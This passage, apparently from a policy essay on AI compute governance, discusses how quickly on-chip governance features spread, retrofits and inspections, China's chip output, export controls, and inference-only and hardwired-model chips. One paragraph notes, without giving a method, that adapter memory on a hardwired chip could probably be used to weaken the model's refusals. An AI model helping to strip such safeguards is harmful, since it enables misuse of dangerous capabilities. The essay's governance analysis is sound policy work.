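Recent growth has been near the top of this range. Epoch AI's October figure of 2.5 times a year is for quarterly chip sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the world's total computing power eventually grows at that rate too. Epoch AI also estimates that this total tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* reports growth of 2.6 times in a more recent year. If the total grows 2.5 times a year, the feature would reach 90% of computing power in two and a half years, compared with four years if growth were only 78% a year.

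The formula assumes that every chip sold has the feature from the first day, but makers keep selling old designs after a new one appears. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs went on sale in late 2024. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that about a year later, one of them, the B300, brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100 brought in less than 10%. If that changeover takes a year, reaching 84% would take closer to three years than two. Four years then looks cautious but not unreasonable, though it would be too short if the boom ended and growth fell to 1.3.

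Retiring old chips would help a little if growth were slow. If owners scrapped every chip at eight years old, about the age at which cloud companies have retired GPUs, the feature would reach 47% instead of 41% after two years. With growth at 2.5, retirement would make almost no difference, because the oldest chips already provide so little of the total.

These percentages can give a misleading impression of safety, because the old chips still work. The world had over 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, so growth of 2.5 times a year would bring it to roughly 40 million by the end of the year. If the feature first appeared 18 months later, about 160 million H100-equivalents would lack it. Two years after that they would be only 16% of the total, but the 10²⁶ FLOP training run from the earlier example needs only 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or about one in 5,500 of them. If development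 took four years instead of 18 months, the computing power without the feature would be ten times larger. (No one can forecast growth that far ahead with confidence, but the ratio shows why an early start matters.)

Chips that cloud companies retire may also be resold. Matching the rated speed of 29,000 H100s would take about 92,000 A100s. At the second-hand price of $1,900 each, they would cost $175 million, which a government or a large company could afford. The buyer would need about a tenth of the A100s that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2022 and 2023, and 37 megawatts for the chips alone. Sellers and power companies would probably notice demand on that scale. Running a stolen model takes far fewer chips, which someone could buy without anyone noticing.

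Leading developers usually buy the newest chips first, so the feature would reach them sooner than these averages suggest. It would therefore work best for checking large training runs by companies that want to comply. It would be much less useful against someone who needs only a few hundred old GPUs.

### Changing the chips already in use

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting essay, lists several ways to deal with older chips, including firmware updates, added hardware and replacement. Inspection can cover them too. The options compare as follows:

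| Option | Time needed | What it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Months | Recent chips whose owners install it | Weak against an owner who attacks the chip physically |
| Added device or enclosure | Perhaps two years to develop, then two to four to install | Chips in known data centres | Easier to attack than a feature built into the chip |
| Inspection | Can start at once | Sites that admit inspectors | Needs many staff |
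| New silicon | 18 months to four years to develop, then several to spread | Every chip with the new design | Leaves old chips as they are |

The two-year figure for an added device comes from Scher and Thiergart, who think engineers could probably design and test one version of a guarantee processor for existing chips in less than that. The essay's installation time comes from a report on such devices, which assumes the work goes smoothly.

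Rapid growth in computing power makes slow retrofits hard to justify. If retrofitting all the chips in use today took four years and total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, those chips would provide less than 3% of the total by the time the work was finished. If computing power grew 1.3-fold a year, they would still provide 35%, so retrofits are worth much more if growth slows. A firmware update avoids this problem because it can reach the old chips while they still provide much of the computing power.

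Concentrated ownership makes retrofits easier to organise. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, and five companies own 71% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks. Installing a device throughout those companies' data centres would cover that 71%, a share that new chips would take about 16 months to reach at current growth. But smuggled GPUs and secret training runs are more likely to be found outside companies such as Amazon and Google. The other 29% has many more owners, some of whom will be harder to find.

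Scher and Thiergart warn that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring, because methods for training over slow links could let several sites of about 5,000 chips work together. Six such sites would be enough for the 29,000-chip run. An agreement between governments would therefore have to cover many sites that nobody would have a commercial reason to retrofit. Inspectors could visit these sites, and Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

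Few people are working on retrofits. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and a team demonstrated an early prototype that month. The essay found no active FlexHEG projects at the time of writing, although a start-up called Tamper Sec was developing physical protection for existing servers. For comparison, Etched put the cost of a single chip project at $50 million to $100 million.

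The essay estimates that retrofitted seals combined with inspections could be in wide use between 2029 and 2033, and fully tamper-proof chips between 2032 and 2037. These dates assume substantial funding and willing chip makers. They also assume that progress since 2024 has taken about a year off CNAS's estimates, which the author admits is very uncertain. The order seems more reliable than the dates, with firmware coming first, then seals that inspectors can check, and tamper-proof chips last.

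### Is the manufacturing window closing?

Ansari argues that the slowest mechanisms must be ready while a few companies in a few allied countries still make all the most advanced chips. Once buyers can get good chips elsewhere, a government can no longer get a feature into nearly all advanced chips by requiring Nvidia and TSMC to include it. China is the main potential source of such alternatives.

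China is still far behind in AI chip output. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and its Ascend 950 has about half the H100's arithmetic speed.

The shortage is mainly in memory. In what it calls a conservative estimate, SemiAnalysis says SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 80,000 wafers a month at its advanced nodes by 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Huawei's Ascend chips would require at most 20,000 of these under SemiAnalysis's baseline forecast. But Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory for its processors. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.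 Even if it smuggled in ten times China's own usable supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease after that, but expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the best lithography machines, which print a chip's circuits. Huawei hopes to make up for this by stacking layers of circuits, and plans its first Ascend chip built this way for 2030.

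A small share of world chip output can still provide a lot of computing power. At their rated speed, 880,000 H100-equivalents could carry out 30 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once, or three the size of GPT-6 Astra's. Real performance would be lower, partly because Huawei's software is less mature. But a single training run can defeat a rule against dangerous training, so the rule could fail even if chips with governance features made up 96% of output.

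In China, the window for governing compute through features in new American chips has nearly closed. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips passed half of the domestic market this year. Nvidia describes itself as "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre chips there, according to the news site Tom's Hardware. American rules require Chinese customers to use inside China any H200s they order, while Beijing has told its technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad, so a buyer can hardly satisfy both governments. Features in new American chips will therefore apply to less and less of China's computing, whatever Huawei's share of the world market.

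Chinese developers are also adapting their models to this hardware. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* describes how DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's chips. Reuters reported that some of V4's training took place on Huawei's chips, though it isn't clear which part. For an agreement to cover such training, the Chinese government would have to put comparable features into those chips or admit inspectors.

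The US could still sell chips to China on a large scale if both governments allowed it. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. CNAS proposed relaxing the presumption of refusal for lower-risk Chinese customers as one reward for designers who build in security features. In January 2026 the US relaxed it for H200-class chips anyway. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), applicants have to certify, among other things, that the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Those conditions protect supply but don't encourage designers to add new security features, and the US can hardly offer them the same concession again.

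Huawei is only beginning to compete outside China. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that the company is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, and that its next chip, the Ascend 960, will go on sale in 2027. Huawei probably won't have many chips to export while there is a shortage at home. Exporting a tenth of its 2026 output would supply 88,000 H100-equivalents, a tiny part of the world market but three times what the 29,000-chip run needs.

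The window could also narrow without progress in Chinese factories. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint, partly because better algorithms let developers do more with the same hardware. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved each year, a task that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 7,000 in two years. More stocks of old chips without governance features would then be large enough for the task.

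Outside China, then, concentrated manufacturing should last until about 2030. If hardened features take 18 months to four years to develop and another three years to spread, they would reach most computing power between mid-2031 and the end of 2033. Ansari is right that the time needed to introduce these features is uncomfortably close to the time that concentration will last. The features would already be in most new chips by 2030 if development went quickly, but in almost none if it took the full four years. Strict rules can also backfire. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly severe export controls speed up the rival country's own innovation. A mandatory feature that foreign buyers distrust might have the same effect, though nobody seems to have modelled that case.

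### More designers and unusual designs

A rule that relied on Nvidia alone would miss a growing share of the world's chips, even if Huawei sold nothing abroad. Nvidia accounted for just over 60% of total computing power in Epoch AI's data, and Google and Amazon made up much of the rest. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in a single quarter of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. OpenAI, Etched and others are adding their own designs.

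Each designer would have to build in a feature, test it and keep it secure, another one-time cost that is hardest for small designers to recover. If it came to $50 million, a company that sold 5.9 million chips a year could recover it in that time at about $8.50 per chip. A company that sold 20,000 would need $2,500 per chip, which could easily use up the chip's cost advantage over a GPU. A strict rule might therefore protect Nvidia from competitors.

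Faster design makes it harder to get security features into new chips. OpenAI's engineers designed a chip in nine months, half the shortest time CNAS estimated for hardening the security features. A designer working at that pace would need a finished security module to copy into the chip. CNAS recommended that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publish standards and reference designs for this purpose. Most designers of specialised chips depend on the same few factories and memory makers, so a government could enforce a rule requiring security features through those suppliers instead of dealing with every new start-up.

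Performance thresholds also work poorly for specialised chips. The US score multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, but leaves out how fast the chip reads its memory. Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processor, which performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so both would score about 8,000. But one version reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second and the other at 4. Huawei intends the first for reading users' prompts, which takes mostly arithmetic, and the second for work that depends more on memory, such as writing the answers.

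How competitive a chip looks depends on the measure. Epoch AI finds that, on 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's B300 has nearly seven times the peak speed of the faster-memory version of Huawei's Ascend 950. But the B300 has only twice the memory bandwidth, and it costs about twice as much if Huawei charges $20,000 for its chip, as Epoch AI assumes. For work limited by memory bandwidth, the two would be about equal value for money.

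Inference capacity has also been growing faster than operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when total computing power grew 2.6-fold. A fixed threshold therefore allows more useful inference as chips improve. The US has already added a memory bandwidth limit to its test for which chips can be sold to China more easily, which helps, but one additional metric won't account for every chip design.

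A chip with a model built in is an extreme case. Taalas's HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens per second with a model of 8 billion weights, which takes about 136 trillion multiply-and-add steps per second. If its arithmetic counts as 8-bit, the score is:

2 × 136 × 8 ≈ 2,200

The HC1's score is less than half the 4,800 threshold and about a seventh of the H200's, though its theoretical peak may be higher, which would raise its score. Yet the HC1 gives a single user answers about 70 times as fast as an H200. This hardly matters for Llama 3.1 8B, a public and fairly weak model. But a set of 125 such chips could hold a model with a trillion weights, and each chip might still score below the threshold. The formula does not account for the model, so a regulator would need a separate test for what is built into the chip.

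### Chips that can run models but not train them

Specialisation could also make governance easier. If some chips could only run finished models, governments might allow those to be sold freely and reserve strict rules for chips that can train new ones. Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the mechanisms whose development has to start early.

A chip that trains a model has to store intermediate results, work backwards through them to find how each weight should change, and exchange those changes with other chips. A chip designed only for inference can omit much of the memory and many of the links this requires. Limiting the bandwidth between groups of GPUs is also meant to restrict training, but inspectors have to keep checking for extra cables, whereas the design of an inference-only chip is fixed at manufacture.

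Chips sold for inference may still be able to train models. The backward pass used in training, like inference, consists largely of matrix multiplications, so a programmable inference chip might be able to run it slowly. There don't seem to be any published measurements of how slowly, or of how much extra equipment would overcome the chip's limits. A designer who wanted the chip to count as inference-only would have to show that training on it is impractical even for an owner who writes new software, which is much harder than showing that it is poor value for training.

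Inference chips can also help with training indirectly. In INTELLECT-2, the reinforcement learning run described earlier, generating attempts took four times as much computing as adjusting the weights. Inference-only chips that can load new weights could do that 80% of the work, and GPUs would be needed only for the rest. A company that uses half its GPUs to answer customers' questions could also move that work to inference-only chips, doubling the GPUs it has for training. A country free to buy inference-only chips could do the same, so selling them would weaken a limit on training chips even if no one trained a model on them.

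### Hardwired models as a safeguard

A chip with a model built in is more restrictive than one that can load different weights:

| | Programmable inference-only chip | Inference-only chip for one architecture | Chip for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it train a model? | Perhaps slowly | Probably not | No |
| Can it run a stolen model? | Yes | Yes, if the architecture fits | No |
| Can it generate attempts while another model trains? | Yes | Yes, if the architecture fits | No, because its weights never change |
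| Can the owner correct a flaw in the model? | Yes | Yes | Only partly |

*AI baked into silicon*, an essay on Taalas, points out that hardwiring also limits how fast a dangerous model could spread, because a person has to obtain a chip to misuse it, whereas anyone can copy public weights. This only helps if the model's weights aren't already public. Llama 3.1's were, so hardwiring it adds no protection. A state laboratory might also be able to open a chip and read the weights from its wiring, though nobody seems to have tested how difficult that would be.

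The same essay compares the risks of hardwired chips to those of open models. The maker can't see what users do with the chip, withdraw their access or repair the model. If someone discovers a year after sale that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, every chip keeps that ability. An honest data centre operator could put a filter in front of the chip or switch it off, but a hostile owner would do neither. An expiring licence would allow a recall, but it would also bring the foreign control that buyers object to.

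The built-in safeguards are not permanent either. The HC1 accepts small adapters in rewritable memory, and according to the essay, someone with resources could probably use this memory to weaken a model's refusals. A designer could leave out the adapter memory, but honest owners would then lose their only way to adjust the model. Either way, the developer would have to finish testing the model for dangerous abilities before the factory made the chips. Taalas's two-month design process leaves little time for that if customers want the newest model.

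The essay also suggests selling these chips to countries that want some independence. A government might buy a million of them with a model adapted to its language, and use them for public administration and health care. The seller couldn't switch the chips off, and the buyer couldn't use them to run a military model. This could be a better offer for Brazil, which might refuse GPUs that need a monthly licence from Washington.

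But Brazil would be independent only until it wanted a better model. It would then have to go back to the seller for new chips, so obsolescence would work rather like the expiry of a very long licence. Obsolescence would be a poor safeguard, because a model that customers no longer want can still have all its dangerous abilities.

Most commercial buyers would want compensation for the risk. In the payback example, a chip whose model keeps its users for nine months on average has an expected loss of $3,000. The seller or a government would have to cover that loss, which comes to $3 billion for a million chips. Etched moved away from a chip limited to one architecture before delivering its first rack, which suggests that even this milder restriction was hard to sell. A ministry whose work rarely changes might accept the risk more readily.

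Hardwired chips would give the US little leverage over China. According to the essay, Taalas uses a manufacturing process a few generations old, so China might be able to make similar chips itself. It could then move routine inference onto them and free its GPUs and Ascend chips for training. The essay argues that this probably wouldn't be worthwhile as long as leading models change every six months or so, because the same factories could make more flexible chips instead.

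Since nobody can recall a hardwired chip, a cautious government would approve one for general export only if it would also be comfortable with the public release of the model's weights. The chip's restrictions would still prevent the buyer from using its computing power for any other model. That could make hardwired chips a reasonable export to a country that the US doesn't trust with GPUs, if the country has enough work for the model and no better supplier.
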